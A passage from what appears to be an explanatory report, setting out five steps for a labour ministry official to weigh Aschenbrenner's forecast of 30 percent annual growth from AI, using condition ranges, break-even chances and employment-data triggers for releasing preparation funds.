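A reader can weigh a forecast of this kind in five steps. For example, suppose an official in a labour ministry is deciding whether to spend the 2 on preparation, and the forecast is Aschenbrenner's claim, from the table of forecasts, of growth of 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead.

1. **Write the claim out in full, with its variable, period and conditions.** Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, so the decade ends around 2034. The claim assumes AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He gives no rule for checking it, so the official has to choose one, such as official American real GDP growth reaching 30 percent in some year before 2035.

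2. **Estimate each condition separately, as a range.** The official might give AI of that strength a 20 to 60 percent chance of arriving within a few years of his date. If it does arrive, 30 percent growth by 2034 might have a 1 to 10 percent chance, given how long firms have taken to adopt past technologies and how much investment it would require. Multiplying the low figures and then the high ones gives the whole claim between 0.2 and 6 percent.

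3. **Replace the forecast with the event that matters to the decision.** A labour ministry needs the chance that a great many people will lose their jobs within a few years. That could happen with growth of 8 percent, or in a recession, and 30 percent growth could in principle leave most people employed. The official might put the chance at 3 to 20 percent, a range that owes little to Aschenbrenner's figure.

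4. **Work out the break-even chance and see where the range falls.** On the numbers in the example, preparing is the cheapest policy from 2.4 to 29 percent, so the official should spend the 2 and can leave the argument about 30 percent growth to others. If the range had crossed a break-even point, the next step would have been to look for a cheaper or more easily reversed measure before trying to improve the estimate.

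5. **Choose a trigger and a review date in advance.** The trigger has to name its data. Brynjolfsson's dashboard with the payroll company ADP, which tracks 4.6 million workers, already shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, according to Lichtenberg. A trigger based on young workers alone might therefore release the other 8 immediately, although nobody has established that AI is the cause. The official could instead require a fall of that size among workers of all ages, on at least two of the measures of exposure that Slok compared, and look at the whole plan again at the end of 2028, when Aschenbrenner's date for AGI will have passed.
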